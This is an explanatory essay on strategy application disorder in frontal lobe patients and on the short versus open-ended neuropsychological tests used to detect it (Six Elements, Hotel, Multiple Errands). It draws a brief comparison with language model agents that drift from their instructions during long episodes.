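# Frontal patients who pass short tests and fail long open-ended tasks, and what they tell us about language model agents

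## What does it mean to pass the tests and fail the task?

Strategy application disorder is a pattern of disorganised behaviour in some people with frontal lobe damage. Someone with the disorder can have a high IQ, normal language and normal scores on the tests that clinicians use to detect frontal damage, and still be unable to organise a shopping trip. Each errand is easy on its own, but the person has trouble deciding which to do first, when to leave one for the next, and what to go back for. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) measured the pattern in three people with head injuries, using sets of simple tasks that took 15 to 30 minutes. Later research on the disorder builds on their work.

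Developers of artificial intelligence now face what looks like a similar problem in some language models, which do well on short evaluations but stop following their instructions when they work alone for hours. The comparison could easily be wrong, since two systems can fail in the same way for unrelated reasons. Judging it requires a fairly exact idea of what the patients can and cannot do, so the brain region and the tests come first.

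### The frontal lobes and executive function

The frontal lobes are at the front of the brain's two halves, behind the forehead. At the rear edge of each is the motor strip, which sends out commands for movement. In front of that is a premotor band, which chains single movements into fluent sequences, and everything further forward is prefrontal cortex (Calvin and Ojemann, 1994, *Conversations with Neil's Brain*). Damage confined to prefrontal cortex does not cause paralysis. It is easy to miss because patients can still walk, talk and handle objects.

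Executive functions are the abilities people use to set goals, plan, switch between activities and check their own behaviour. Neuropsychologists began using the term widely in the 1980s. Clinicians had earlier spoken of a "frontal lobe syndrome", and the newer term has the advantage of not assuming a location. Calvin and Ojemann know of no stroke or tumour at a single spot that has abolished a person's ability to decide what to do next. They argue that the frontal lobe comes closest to an executive department, but that its two-way connections to the temporal and parietal lobes are so thick that a committee is a better comparison. A frontal injury and an executive problem are therefore separate findings, and a patient can have one without much of the other.

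### Five standard tests

Five short tests come up repeatedly in studies of these patients.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by the colour, shape or number of their symbols. The examiner doesn't state the rule but says "right" or "wrong" after each card, and changes the rule partway through without warning. The typical frontal patient learns the first rule but keeps sorting by it after the change, despite repeatedly being told "wrong".

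In the Stroop test, a person sees colour words printed in ink of a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. They have to name the ink colour and resist reading the word aloud.

In a verbal fluency test, the person says as many words as possible that begin with a given letter, usually in one minute. The neuropsychologist Brenda Milner did much of the early testing of frontal patients. According to Kolb's *Brenda Milner*, people with left frontal damage produced few words but had normal verbal recall, while people with left temporal damage showed the reverse.

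The Trail Making Test is a timed pencil-and-paper task. In Part A the person joins numbered circles in order, and in Part B they alternate between numbers and letters (1, A, 2, B and so on).

The Tower of London, a relative of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, has coloured beads on three pegs. The person moves them one at a time to match a goal arrangement in as few moves as possible, so they have to plan the moves in advance.

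These tests do detect frontal damage, at least on average. Shallice and Cipolotti, in *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*, match several of them to separate abilities (card sorting to switching lines of thought, Stroop to inhibition, the Tower of Hanoi to planning) and report that patients with frontal lesions typically do badly on them. Short tests can also catch people breaking rules. In a drawing task that *Brenda Milner* describes, patients had five minutes to make as many doodles as they could, none of which was allowed to depict anything. People with right frontal damage drew few designs, and often drew recognisable things such as stick figures. So the patients who pass the standard tests and then fail at errands are a subgroup, not the usual result of a frontal injury.

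A normal score proves less than it appears to. Healthy people vary widely on the Stroop test, and Shallice and Cipolotti point out that this spread makes an impairment easier to detect in a group than in one patient. Someone who was very quick before an injury can slow down considerably and still score in the normal range. Low scores are not reliable evidence of frontal damage either. Shallice and Cipolotti cite later research showing that Part B of the Trail Making Test is not specific to frontal damage. Some patients with definite frontal damage do well on card sorting, and damage in many other regions can lower the score.

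These patients might simply have a mild general impairment that shows up on a long string of errands but not on short, easy tests. Burgess (2000), in *Strategy application disorder*, instead concludes that executive function must consist of at least some separable parts, because he finds striking dissociations between performance on tests of everyday multitasking and performance on both card sorting and verbal fluency. His conclusion is plausible, but patients who pass the easy test and fail the hard one cannot establish it without patients who show the opposite profile, or comparison groups with the same general ability.

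### What the examiner does for the patient

All five are structured tests, meaning that the examiner supplies one problem at a time and says when to start and stop. Each problem is explicit and takes a few minutes at most. The tests also support the person in other ways. In card sorting, the examiner comments on every response, and on the Trail Making Test, the examiner points out mistakes immediately. In the Tower of London, the goal arrangement stays in view while the person works. The Stroop sheet lays out the words in the order they are to be done.

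That leaves the patient very little to organise. Patients don't have to choose between several things worth doing, notice that they have spent ten minutes on something that deserved three, or keep to a rule while busy with something else. Most importantly, they never have to act on a delayed intention, which is something one has decided to do later, with other activity in between, because the examiner tells them when to start the next thing.

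In an open-ended task, by contrast, the person decides what to do next, for how long, and when to switch. Cooking a meal is the usual example, and running errands in a shopping centre is another. Neuropsychologists often call this "multitasking", which can mislead, because the cook mostly does one thing at a time. The difficulty is that the cook has to put the vegetables on while still attending to the sauce, without any cue for when to do it.

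Calvin and Ojemann retell an observation by Alexander Luria, the Soviet neuropsychologist who worked with soldiers wounded in the Second World War, that shows how much an examiner's prompting can help. A patient with prefrontal damage lies in bed with his arms under the covers. When asked to raise an arm, he seems unable to. But he can take the arm out from under the covers when asked, and if the examiner then asks him to raise it, he does so smoothly. He lacked only the intermediate step, which the examiner supplied. Patients like this are far more impaired than those with strategy application disorder, who could raise the arm without this prompting. But the observation makes it easier to see how a person might do well for an hour in a clinic, where someone else supplies all the intermediate steps, and badly for the rest of the day.

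Pace may matter as well. Calvin and Ojemann mention a study of people who had undergone frontal lobe surgery for epilepsy, in which the patients only had to count clicks or taps on a finger. They did fine at around seven a second but lost count at one a second. Calvin and Ojemann think this is because the slow version takes vigilance and the fast one does not. If so, a simple task can still be demanding, and a boring task with gaps in it can be harder for these patients than a faster one.

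Short tests give every patient the same problem, the same time and the same prompts so that a clinician can compare the score with those of hundreds of healthy people. An afternoon of cooking at home doesn't allow that comparison, so the first evidence that something was missing came from families.

### Early cases

In December 1928, the Montreal neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on his own sister, who was 43 and had a tumour in the right frontal lobe (Leblanc, 2019, *Against the Current*). He removed the tissue from just in front of the motor strip to the very front of the brain. She left hospital with no neurological deficits and went back to her household. When Penfield first presented the case in 1930, he reported no frontal symptoms and supposed that other parts of the brain had taken over while the tumour slowly grew. By 1932 he had changed his mind. His sister had not been running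 the house up to her own standard, and he now saw in her "a lack of capacity for planned administration".

Penfield and his colleague Evans published the case in the journal *Brain* in 1935. Later writers remember it for a dinner. Calvin and Ojemann write that the patient could once spend four hours cooking a five-course Christmas meal and have every dish ready on time, but that after the operation a family dinner left her distressed and confused because she could no longer get organised. Mind Hacks' *The hardest cut* (2007), a short history of the operation, adds that she lost none of her eloquence or good humour.

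This is a single case, and the tumour had already crossed into the patient's other frontal lobe. It grew back, and she died about two years after the first operation, so nobody can say how much of the trouble came from the missing tissue. The case is better evidence about measurement. A skilled observer who knew her intimately found nothing wrong at first, because the deficit appeared only when she had a household to run.

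Another of Penfield's patients, W.B., had a normal examination and no complaints after a large left frontal removal in 1929. His father, who had been his only employer, remarked that W.B. "never had a job that I didn't get for him". Penfield concluded that the patient had lost much of his initiative. But the father dated the change from a skull fracture at 16, many years before the surgery, so his remark is poor evidence about what the operation did.

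Leblanc describes a 1939 report by the psychologist Donald Hebb on six patients who took intelligence tests after Penfield had removed a large part of their left or right frontal lobe. Every score either rose after surgery or stayed in the normal range, and Hebb inferred that frontal removal has at most a small effect on such tests. But the operations also stopped or reduced seizures. Penfield credited a later patient's improvement to the end of epileptic activity in the surrounding brain, and a similar gain in Hebb's patients could have hidden a loss from the surgery.

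The best-known modern case is EVR, an accountant whom Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. He had a large tumour at the base of both frontal lobes. Six years after surgeons removed it, he had a high IQ and did well on neuropsychological tests. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* (2018), which presents the case as a model for later research, reports that his memory was also above average. But in the meantime he had lost a series of jobs, gone bankrupt after a venture with a disreputable partner, and divorced twice in two years. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more. He would compare each one's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management, drive past to see how busy it was, and still not decide.

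Schneider and Koenigs (2017) group EVR and the 1991 strategy application patients with others who had damage to the ventromedial (lower middle) part of the prefrontal cortex. The grouping makes sense anatomically, but EVR and Penfield's sister seem to have had different problems. She had a clear goal but could not coordinate the steps towards it, whereas he could analyse his options at length but struggled to choose one, and often chose badly when he did. Calvin and Ojemann recognise that an anecdote can settle little about the cause of such failures. Penfield's sister might have been unable to make a plan, keep it in mind, or monitor its progress, or she might have made several plans and been unable to pick one. Any of these problems would have ruined the dinner. Telling them apart requires an open-ended task that an examiner can watch and score, with healthy people doing it for comparison.

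### Agents, episodes and harnesses

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In a chat, it produces a reply and waits. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It chooses an action with a tool, such as opening a file or running a search, reads the result, and chooses again. An episode is one continuous run of an agent on a task, from the first instruction to the end, and may last from a minute to many hours.

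A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can take into account at one time. The instructions, the agent's earlier actions and everything its tools have returned must all fit inside, so a long episode can become too long for it. A common remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the episode with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. The harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, plans and reminders, usually handles compaction too.

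Suppose an agent has to update 200 pages of a program's documentation without changing the program, and list any page where the two disagree. On the first page, the instructions come right before the work. By page 150, a lot of other text has come in between, or the harness has compacted the early part of the episode into a summary. If the summary left out the rule against changing the program, the model may no longer have that rule in any form. If the agent then starts correcting the program to match the documentation, it has drifted, meaning that it has moved away from its assigned goal or rules during the episode.

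A short evaluation gives the failures seen in long tasks little chance to occur. Typically the model answers one question, and a scorer compares the answer with a key. The next question starts with an empty context window, so nothing carries over. An examiner testing a patient with a deck of cards does something similar. On a long task, the agent may have to divide the work itself, return to items it has put aside, and judge when it has finished.

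Length and openness are separate properties, but studies of patients and of agents tend to change them together. A ten-hour episode in which a harness gives an agent one small subtask at a time, with a check after each, is long but highly structured. A five-minute task with three competing goals and no prompts is short but open-ended. The shopping trip is both longer and more open-ended than card sorting. When a patient or an agent passes the short structured test and fails the long open-ended one, the result alone does not show which difference caused the failure.

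## How do the Six Elements and Multiple Errands tests work, and what do they predict?

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess introduced two open-ended tasks that an examiner can score. The Six Elements Test is done at a desk, and the Multiple Errands Test in a shopping street.

### The Six Elements Test

In the Six Elements test, a person does three kinds of work: describing recent journeys aloud, writing down the names of pictures, and solving arithmetic problems (Logie, Law and colleagues, 2010, *Multitasking, working memory and remembering intentions*). Each kind has two parts, which makes six, and the person has 15 minutes, which isn't enough to finish them all.

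The two rules are that the person must do some of every part and must not do the two parts of the same kind back to back. For example, someone who stops work on the first set of sums has to name pictures or describe a journey before starting the second set.

Early items in each part earn more points than later ones, so the first few sums in an untouched set are worth more than another ten in a half-finished one. The best plan is to spend about two and a half minutes on each part, alternating between kinds of task, and most people could work that out before starting. It is harder to stop partway through a page of sums, with the next one in view, when it is time to switch.

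Clinicians mostly use a modified version from the Behavioural Assessment of the Dysexecutive Syndrome (BADS), a set of tests that Barbara Wilson and colleagues published in 1996. It lasts ten minutes and replaces points for single items with a simpler score based on how many of the six parts the person attempts and whether they follow the rule about order. *Characterizing executive dysfunctions in patients with schizo-obsessive comorbidity*, a 2026 study, used a Chinese version with dictation, arithmetic and picture naming. In the five-minute children's version used in *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking*, children count pictures, name pictures, and sort beads or nuts and bolts.

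The simpler score may miss a lot. In *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke*, Roussel, Martinaud and colleagues (2016) gave stroke patients a French adaptation of the Six Elements Test as one of seven executive tests, and compared them with 780 healthy people. They set the cut-off so that about 5% of healthy people would score below it. About 16% of the patients scored below it on the Six Elements Test, against 43% on verbal fluency. The patients had many kinds of stroke, and only about a third of those with a visible lesion had damage to the frontal cortex. The Six Elements Test also came last when a patient was too tired for the full set, so some of the weakest patients may never have taken it. Even so, the result counts against using the test as a general screen for executive problems, and its value depends on finding people whom the other tests miss.

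### The Multiple Errands Test

The original errands took place in Lamb's Conduit Street, near the National Hospital in London. The person carried a list that included simple purchases, such as a brown loaf and a packet of pastilles. They also had to be at a certain place at a certain time, and to find out several pieces of information, such as the name of the coldest place in Britain the day before, and send them on a postcard.

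The order of the errands mattered because the person had to spend as little money as possible, could enter a shop only to buy something, and could not enter the same shop twice. The list also left some problems unstated. For example, the person had to send a postcard but had no pen to write it with. Someone who noticed this early could buy a cheap pen while in a shop for something else, but by the end they might have already used their one visit to the shop that sold pens. None of this takes much intelligence, but it does require looking at the whole list before starting.

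An examiner follows the person and writes down what happens. Shallice and Burgess sorted the mistakes into four classes. A task failure is an errand the person doesn't start or doesn't finish. A rule break is an action the instructions forbid, and the examiner also notes breaches of ordinary social rules, such as jumping a queue. An inefficiency is a poor way of doing something permitted, such as leaving a queue and then rejoining it. An interpretation failure is a misunderstanding of the instruction.

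An interview afterwards is sometimes needed to tell the classes of error apart. In *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, Antoniak, Clores and colleagues (2019) describe a healthy participant who bought an unneeded item, which looked careless. The participant had understood the instructions to mean that everything on the list had to be in hand at the end, and so had bought a spare item to return to customer service for one of the errands.

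### What makes these situations hard

Burgess set out eight features that a meal, a round of errands and a busy morning at work have in common:

- There are several separate tasks to complete.
- They have to be interleaved to fit the time available.
- The person can do only one of them at a time.
- Interruptions occur, and some things do not go to plan.
- Nothing in the situation signals when to go back to a task, so the person has to act on a delayed intention.
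- The tasks differ in priority, difficulty and length.
- The person decides what counts as good enough.
- There is no immediate feedback, so a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

Card sorting has almost none of these features. The Six Elements Test has most of them, but it is done at a desk, where nothing unexpected happens. The Multiple Errands Test is done in a real street, where interruptions occur naturally, and some later versions add one deliberately.

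The Greenwich test, which Burgess, Veitch and colleagues published in 2000, was designed to score the stages of such a task separately. According to Logie and colleagues, people had ten minutes to divide between building small models from plastic Meccano, sorting beads by colour and tracing tangled lines on paper. The examiner gave separate scores for how well they learned the rules, made a plan, followed it and recounted afterwards what they had done. The three tasks stayed in full view throughout, so people could see how far they had got with each. Logie and colleagues point out that people therefore had little need to track their progress in their heads, unlike in most kitchen or office work.

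### The Hotel test and its score

Tom Manly and colleagues (2002) kept the design of the Six Elements Test but replaced its tasks with hotel work. Goitia, Manes and colleagues (2017) describe the procedure in detail in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in euthymic Bipolar Disorder*. The person sits at a desk with five jobs: making up bills, sorting coins from a charity collection, looking up telephone numbers, sorting conference labels and proofreading. They have 15 minutes to do some of each job and estimate how long each would take to finish. To see the time, they must lift a cover off the clock and then put it back. They must also remember to press a button to open the hotel's garage doors at 6 minutes and close them at 12.

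The main score measures how unevenly the person divides the time. An equal share is 3 minutes per job. The examiner takes the difference between 3 minutes and the time actually spent on each job, ignores whether it is over or under, and adds up the five differences. An even split scores 0. Two made-up examples show how the score behaves:

| Job | Anna: minutes | Anna: deviation | Ben: minutes | Ben: deviation |
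|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | 9 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Coins | 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Telephone numbers | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Labels | 0 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Proofreading | 0 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 15 | 14 |

Anna and Ben get the same score, although Anna never started two of the jobs and Ben tried all five, so examiners usually also report the number of jobs attempted. The score also counts every misplaced minute twice, because an extra minute on the bills leaves another job a minute short. Anna's 14 minutes of deviation therefore come from 7 misplaced minutes. The worst possible score is 24, for someone who spends the whole time on one job.

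Healthy people divide their time quite unevenly. In the study by Goitia and colleagues, 35 healthy adults deviated from an even split by an average of 316 seconds, a little over 5 minutes. Nineteen people with bipolar disorder, tested between mood episodes, averaged 596 seconds.

Clinicians had no large healthy sample to compare patients with until Milia-Argeiti's 2022 thesis, *The Hotel Test of multitasking*, reported scores from 648 adults in the Cambridge area. They took a ten-minute version without the garage doors, in which an equal share is 2 minutes per task. The median deviation was 270 seconds. Scores got worse with age and better with education and vocabulary, but these explained only about a tenth of the variation between people. In one worked example, a 48-year-old man with 17 years of education and above-average vocabulary deviates by 410 seconds. The thesis's formula predicts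 about 236 for him, but 410 is still at the 15th percentile, the low end of the ordinary range. A single poor Hotel score in a clinic is therefore weak evidence of a deficit.

More than half of the sample tried all five jobs, so the number tried cannot distinguish a good performance from a very good one. Milia-Argeiti expects this score to miss mild impairments for the same reason.

In the ten-minute version, if the person has not switched jobs after five minutes, the examiner reminds them that the aim is to try all five. An open-ended task is supposed to leave out this kind of prompt, and the reminder comes at the point where a patient with strategy application disorder would be going wrong. Milia-Argeiti also removed three people who had done only one job, reasoning that they had probably misunderstood the instructions or that someone had entered the data wrongly. That makes sense for healthy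 volunteers, but a patient could get the same score because of the deficit the test is meant to detect.

### Errands in hospitals, stores and simulations

The errands test is closer to daily life than any desk test, but it is much harder to run. Logie and colleagues list the practical problems. Local businesses have to agree, staff have to take the patient there and back, and a shop the test depends on may be shut that day. Some people already know the street. An examiner following close behind may also change how a person shops. In the original version, most healthy people made so few mistakes that the test could not distinguish between them.

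Knight and colleagues (2002) moved the errands into a hospital and simplified them. Caletti, Paoli and colleagues (2013), in *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning among bipolar, schizophrenic patients*, describe an adaptation with 12 subtasks, including collecting an envelope from a secretary, buying a bottle of mineral water, using the internal telephone and posting something. A hospital is safer and more convenient than a street, and the patient is often there anyway. But hospitals differ in layout and shops, so each one needs its own list of errands, and the lists may not be equally hard.

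Antoniak and colleagues in Toronto tried to get round this with errands that would work in any large department store. Their test has 12 tasks and nine rules. The person gets a $10 note and may spend no more than $8. They may not go back into a side aisle they have already visited, do more than two tasks at the customer service desk, or speak to the examiner unless a task calls for it. Partway through, the examiner interrupts to ask for a store flyer, which the person must hand over only at the end. If the person asks for help, the examiner gives one of two stock replies, such as "I'll leave that up to you".

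Fourteen healthy adults, most of them young and well educated, completed an average of 10.8 tasks correctly and left none out, but they did break rules. Nine spoke to the examiner, six overspent and five went back into a side aisle. When asked why, several said they had forgotten the rule. Some participants knew the examiners, which may explain the talking. One paid with a personal credit card to use the self-checkout and avoid the queue, which is sensible in a shop and shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a mistake outside a clinic. Participants took between 14 and 41 minutes, which seems to have depended mostly on how busy the store was.

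A rule break alone is therefore not a sign of brain damage. An examiner has to know how often a healthy person would break the rules with the same list in the same place.

Simulations give the examiner that control. *The relationship between internet-gaming experience and executive functions measured by virtual environment* describes the Edinburgh Virtual Errands Test, which takes place in a four-storey building on a computer screen. The person has eight minutes for eight errands, such as carrying a package from one room to another or turning on a cinema at exactly 5 minutes 30 seconds. They may change the order of the list but may enter only the rooms on it. *Available Virtual Reality-Based Tools for Executive Functions*, a 2022 review, describes a virtual town in which the examiner records each attempt on video and can review it for errors. The scoring defines wandering as at least 30 seconds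 of walking around without carrying out a task, and also counts repetitions, such as going to the same doctor's appointment twice.

It is less clear that people organise themselves on a screen as they would in a street. Antoniak and colleagues cite research in which people performed differently in virtual and real settings, although recent headsets have done better, at least for finding one's way. Age may also matter. Logie and colleagues used a task in which people lay a table while starting five breakfast foods at the right times. Middle-aged people did worse than young people on the computer, but the gap in table-laying was smaller with real cutlery and plates. Difficulty using the computer probably explains some of what looked like poor organisation on the screen.

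### Do the scores predict daily life?

Burgess and colleagues (2006) argued that test designers should start from the demands of everyday situations and work back to the abilities involved. Most standard executive tests instead began with a laboratory task or a theory about some mental process, and clinicians later borrowed the task, hoping to learn something from it about patients' lives at home. *The Hotel Test of multitasking* cites a 2006 study by Chaytor and colleagues, in which card sorting, Trail Making and the Stroop test together accounted for only 18 to 20% of the variation in everyday executive ability.

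The argument is good, but a test can resemble daily life without predicting how well people function in it. Psychologists call the resemblance verisimilitude and the prediction veridicality. A shopping test obviously has verisimilitude, but only data can show whether it has veridicality.

Researchers usually check what these tests predict by comparing scores with ratings by someone who knows the patient well. Burgess and colleagues (1998) did this with 92 neurological patients and a range of executive tests. Relatives or carers filled in a questionnaire about problems such as impulsiveness and failing to carry out intentions. Every test, including the standard ones, predicted some of the problems, but different tests predicted different groups of problems. This is further evidence that executive function has separable parts, and a reason to think the short tests have some use outside the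 clinic.

The most impressive figure comes from Knight and colleagues' hospital version, whose scores correlated at .70 with carers' ratings of problems with intentions, against .47 for the best of the standard tests. Squaring these correlations shows that the tests account for about 49% and 22% of the variation in the ratings. But with only 20 patients, the results are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .37 to .87 for the errands test and from about .03 to .76 for the standard test. The errands test may well be the better predictor, but this study is too small to establish it. Dawson and colleagues (2009) also found moderate to strong links with everyday functioning in small groups of people who had had a stroke or a head injury, using a version for the Baycrest hospital in Toronto. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control*, a 2015 review,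 concludes from a study by Alderman and colleagues that errands tests predict everyday difficulties better than tests built around a single mental process.

The errands tests are more reliable, at least in how closely observers agree on scores. In Knight and colleagues' study, agreement between two observers ranged from .81 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Antoniak and colleagues found agreement of .92 to .99 for nearly all the scores in their store version, but only .35 for how often people used a strategy such as checking the list. Internal consistency, which measures how far the items in a score rise and fall together, was .77 in the hospital version and .64 in the store. The lower figure may partly reflect the sample, since the healthy participants made no mistakes on eight of the 12 tasks.

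High agreement between observers means that two people watching the same trip will record the same errors, not that the patient would make those errors again next week. Test-retest reliability is hard to measure because these tests are difficult partly because the tasks are unfamiliar, and someone who has taken the test once knows what to expect. Milia-Argeiti suggests this is one reason the Hotel test and the modified Six Elements Test, which have almost the same design, correlated only modestly when the same 17 patients took both.

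Her thesis also contains the most thorough review of the Hotel test in people with brain injuries. She found 11 studies, none of which had set out to evaluate the test, and no data on its reliability. The evidence was strongest that the test distinguishes patients from healthy people. Five of the six comparisons of time deviation showed a large difference, and she rated the quality of this evidence as moderate. She rated the evidence that the test predicts everyday problems as very low quality, and it came from only two studies with 59 patients in total. In one, time deviation correlated at .35 with a questionnaire about remembering intentions in everyday life. In the other, which used a real delayed task, the Hotel test did not predict performance to the standard the review had set.

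In the Cambridge sample, Hotel scores also had only small correlations with other tests, the largest being about .26 with a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. These small correlations do not necessarily mean that the Hotel test measures something quite separate. In Logie and colleagues' breakfast task, working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) did not predict how well people did. Yet healthy young people did much worse when they had to repeat strings of eight digits while making the breakfast. The task needed working memory, but everyone had enough, so differences between people did not show up in the scores. The Hotel test could depend on fluid intelligence in a similar way, and patients who have lost some of it might fall below the level that the task requires.

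Antoniak and colleagues think the errands test lets an examiner see and count the effects of executive problems on behaviour, but they do not regard it as a measure of executive function. They think laboratory tasks are still better at isolating the process responsible. The errands test may be enough for a clinician who wants to know whether a patient can safely live alone. To find out why the patient fails, the clinician has to give the same patient other tests as well.

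## What did the first patients do wrong?

*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* describes three people, known as AP, DN and FS, whose head injuries involved the prefrontal cortex. AP, the best known, was in his early twenties when he was hurt in a road accident. He kept his excellent intellect and good social skills, but he was so disorganised and so often late that he never returned to work at his former level.

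All three patients scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. The intelligence tests were the Wechsler scales, which combine questions about vocabulary and general knowledge with puzzles and timed tasks. The patients all had severe difficulties on the Six Elements Test and the Multiple Errands Test, and their typical mistake was spending too long on a single task.

This seemingly minor fault badly hurts performance on these tests. Someone who spends five minutes on each part of the Six Elements Test runs out of time after three of the six, and so has three task failures without getting any sum or picture name wrong. In the street, spending ten extra minutes on one errand can mean missing the appointment that the list requires. An examiner who checked only the completed work might find no errors.

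Staying with something too long is also the classic mistake that frontal patients make in card sorting, but these patients generally did well on that standard test. So it seems that a person can drop a sorting rule when told it no longer works, and still fail to leave a page of sums when the clock is the only sign to stop.

### Two patients out of three

Only two of the three patients did well on the other tests of frontal lobe function, a detail that later summaries tend to omit. Shallice and Cipolotti write that three frontal patients performed well on a wide range of such tests, even though Shallice ran the original study. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues are more careful in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (2021). They describe performance as "generally good" on the standard battery, which also included verbal fluency and Part B of the Trail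 Making Test.

The difference matters because the study makes two comparisons. The first is between general ability and open-ended tasks, and all three patients did badly on the open-ended tasks despite normal intelligence, perception and language. The second, more surprising comparison is between the standard frontal tests and the open-ended tasks, and only two patients showed a gap there. The third did badly on both, so whatever lowered the standard scores may also have caused the trouble with errands.

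A patient can also score well on the Wechsler scales after losing some general ability, because the scales partly test vocabulary and general knowledge. Patients mostly learned these before their injury and can keep them while getting worse at solving new problems.

The open-ended tests were new, so the patients' scores meant little without scores from healthy people to compare them with. Healthy people made so few mistakes on the original errands that the test could show a patient was outside the normal range, but not how far outside. Familiarity with the place can also skew the comparison. Tranel and colleagues later ran an errands test in a shopping mall for *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. They limited the healthy group to people who did not know the area, because most of their patients came from out of town.

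### Was it the office?

Clinicians noticed the problem before anyone had a test for it. In 1986 the neurologist Marsel Mesulam wrote that some patients with frontal damage show no impairment in the consulting room but are badly handicapped outside it. He suggested that the office might provide enough structure to suppress the problem. Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2009) call this "Mesulam's mystery" and ask whether the office is responsible or whether the usual tests leave out some of what the prefrontal cortex does.

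The 1991 results favour the second answer. The Six Elements Test takes place at a desk, in the same kind of room as card sorting, and the patients still failed it. If a quiet room and an examiner were enough to keep their behaviour organised, they should have passed. The test removes the examiner's help in deciding what to do next. Burgess and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own case series and review, and expect that clinicians could give better tests without leaving the office.

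### Forgotten rules and lack of effort

A patient who breaks a rule may just have forgotten it. Shallice and Cipolotti mention that, as a precaution, the patients had the rules on a card in front of them during both tests, so nobody had to remember them. Shallice and Burgess concluded that memory problems could not explain the failures.

The patients had the card, so they didn't fail for lack of access to the instructions. But someone absorbed in naming pictures may not read the rule about switching at the right moment, even with the card ten inches away. To divide 15 minutes sensibly, people also have to know which parts they have tried and roughly how long they spent on each, and the card doesn't contain that information.

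Standard memory tests may not settle this either. They mostly ask people to learn something, such as a story or a list of words, and repeat it later. Burgess and colleagues list several kinds of memory that depend on the front of the prefrontal cortex and that clinicians do not routinely test. These include source memory (knowing where or when one learned something) and prospective memory (remembering to carry out a delayed intention). So "memory was normal" can only mean that the patients could learn and recall material when asked. Shallice and Burgess proposed that the patients failed to reactivate intentions after a delay, which many psychologists would call a different kind of memory problem.

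They also excluded lack of motivation. A person who doesn't care about a test would be expected to do little or give up early, but these patients' main error was to work at one task for too long. A general lack of drive should also have lowered some of their standard test scores. Verbal fluency, for example, takes a full minute of sustained effort. In the group studies that Shallice and Cipolotti review, damage to the upper middle part of the frontal lobes impairs fluency and slows reactions, and they think this region energises other mental operations.

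But someone can want to finish a page of sums without caring much about the total score. Six Elements requires caring about the total, because the person has to leave one task unfinished to earn points on another. We can't judge whether the patients cared about the total from their effort on a single task, or from a good IQ score, since IQ tests don't involve that trade-off. Researchers could check by paying people for each part they attempt. If payment made the problem disappear, poor organisation would be a less convincing explanation.

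### GN, PF and a name for the disorder

Goldstein, Burgess and colleagues described a similar patient, GN, in 1993. Surgeons had removed part of his left frontal lobe because of a tumour. His general intellect remained intact after the operation, but he had trouble with decisions at work, and once spent two weeks trying to choose the slides for a presentation. He also did badly on the Multiple Errands Test. His case is useful because he had no head injury and the surgery was on one side only.

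PF, an architect, had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe. Afterwards his IQ was 125, in about the top 5% of the population, and he scored average or better on a wide range of neuropsychological tests. But he could no longer produce designs and had to retire, according to *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, a review of research on the very front of the brain.

In 2000, Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman asked PF to design a new layout for their laboratory, and gave the same task to a healthy architect of similar age and education. PF understood the problem and remarked how simple it was. He used his professional knowledge skilfully to work out what the design needed to do, but he didn't start a preliminary design until two thirds of the way through the session. Goel and Grafman thought he could still develop an idea in more detail, which they called a vertical transformation,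 but had lost the ability to move from one idea to a different kind of idea, which they called a lateral transformation.

It is debatable whether PF had the same problem as AP. PF had only one task, with no errands to interleave and no rule about order. His difficulty may have been with what Shallice and Cipolotti call a less well-structured problem, where the goal, the starting point or the effects of each possible step are not fully specified. Laying out a laboratory is a problem of this kind, unlike the Tower of London. Yet he also stayed too long in one phase of the work when he had no cue to move on, much as the 1991 patients stayed too long on one task. His case is better evidence for a general gap between performance on structured tests and on open-ended work than for any particular account of multitasking.

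The name of the disorder comes from the title of the 1991 paper. Goldstein's group was using "strategy application disorder" by 1993, and in 2000 Burgess defined it in a way that required normal performance on traditional tests. He said good cases were rare in the literature, though he thought those that existed showed a characteristic pattern. Taken strictly, his definition excludes one of the original three patients, whose scores on other frontal tests were not normal.

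Other names for the problem have slightly different meanings. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, a review of the research, uses "frontal lobe paradox" and "knowing-doing dissociation" interchangeably for people who can describe a sensible course of action and then fail to carry it out. Its early example is the accountant EVR, who had an IQ of over 130 and high verbal fluency. But the main contrast in 1991 was between tasks the patients did well, such as sorting cards and solving problems, and a different set of tasks they failed. Because they had done the first tasks well and not just talked about them, the finding is harder to dismiss as a case of people who interview well.

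### What three selected patients can show

The 1991 study had only three patients, though Scopus, a citation database, lists more than 1,700 publications that cite it. Three patients are enough to test the claim that anyone who passes the standard frontal tests can organise everyday tasks, because a single clear exception refutes it.

Shallice and Cipolotti go further and say that the study showed multitasking to be a separable frontal function. They reason roughly that an injury removes one component of the brain and leaves the rest working as before, so the tasks a patient now fails are those that needed the missing component. They admit that recovery complicates this, because months after an injury the brain has also changed in other ways. And without patients who fail the short tests but manage the errands, the errands could still be a harder test of the same ability.

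Selection creates another problem. Suppose 100 patients pass the standard tests and then take an open-ended test that 5% of healthy people fail. About five would fail by chance even if all 100 could organise themselves normally, and a researcher who wrote up only those five would seem to have found a disorder. I doubt chance explains the 1991 patients, who had severe difficulties on two different tests.

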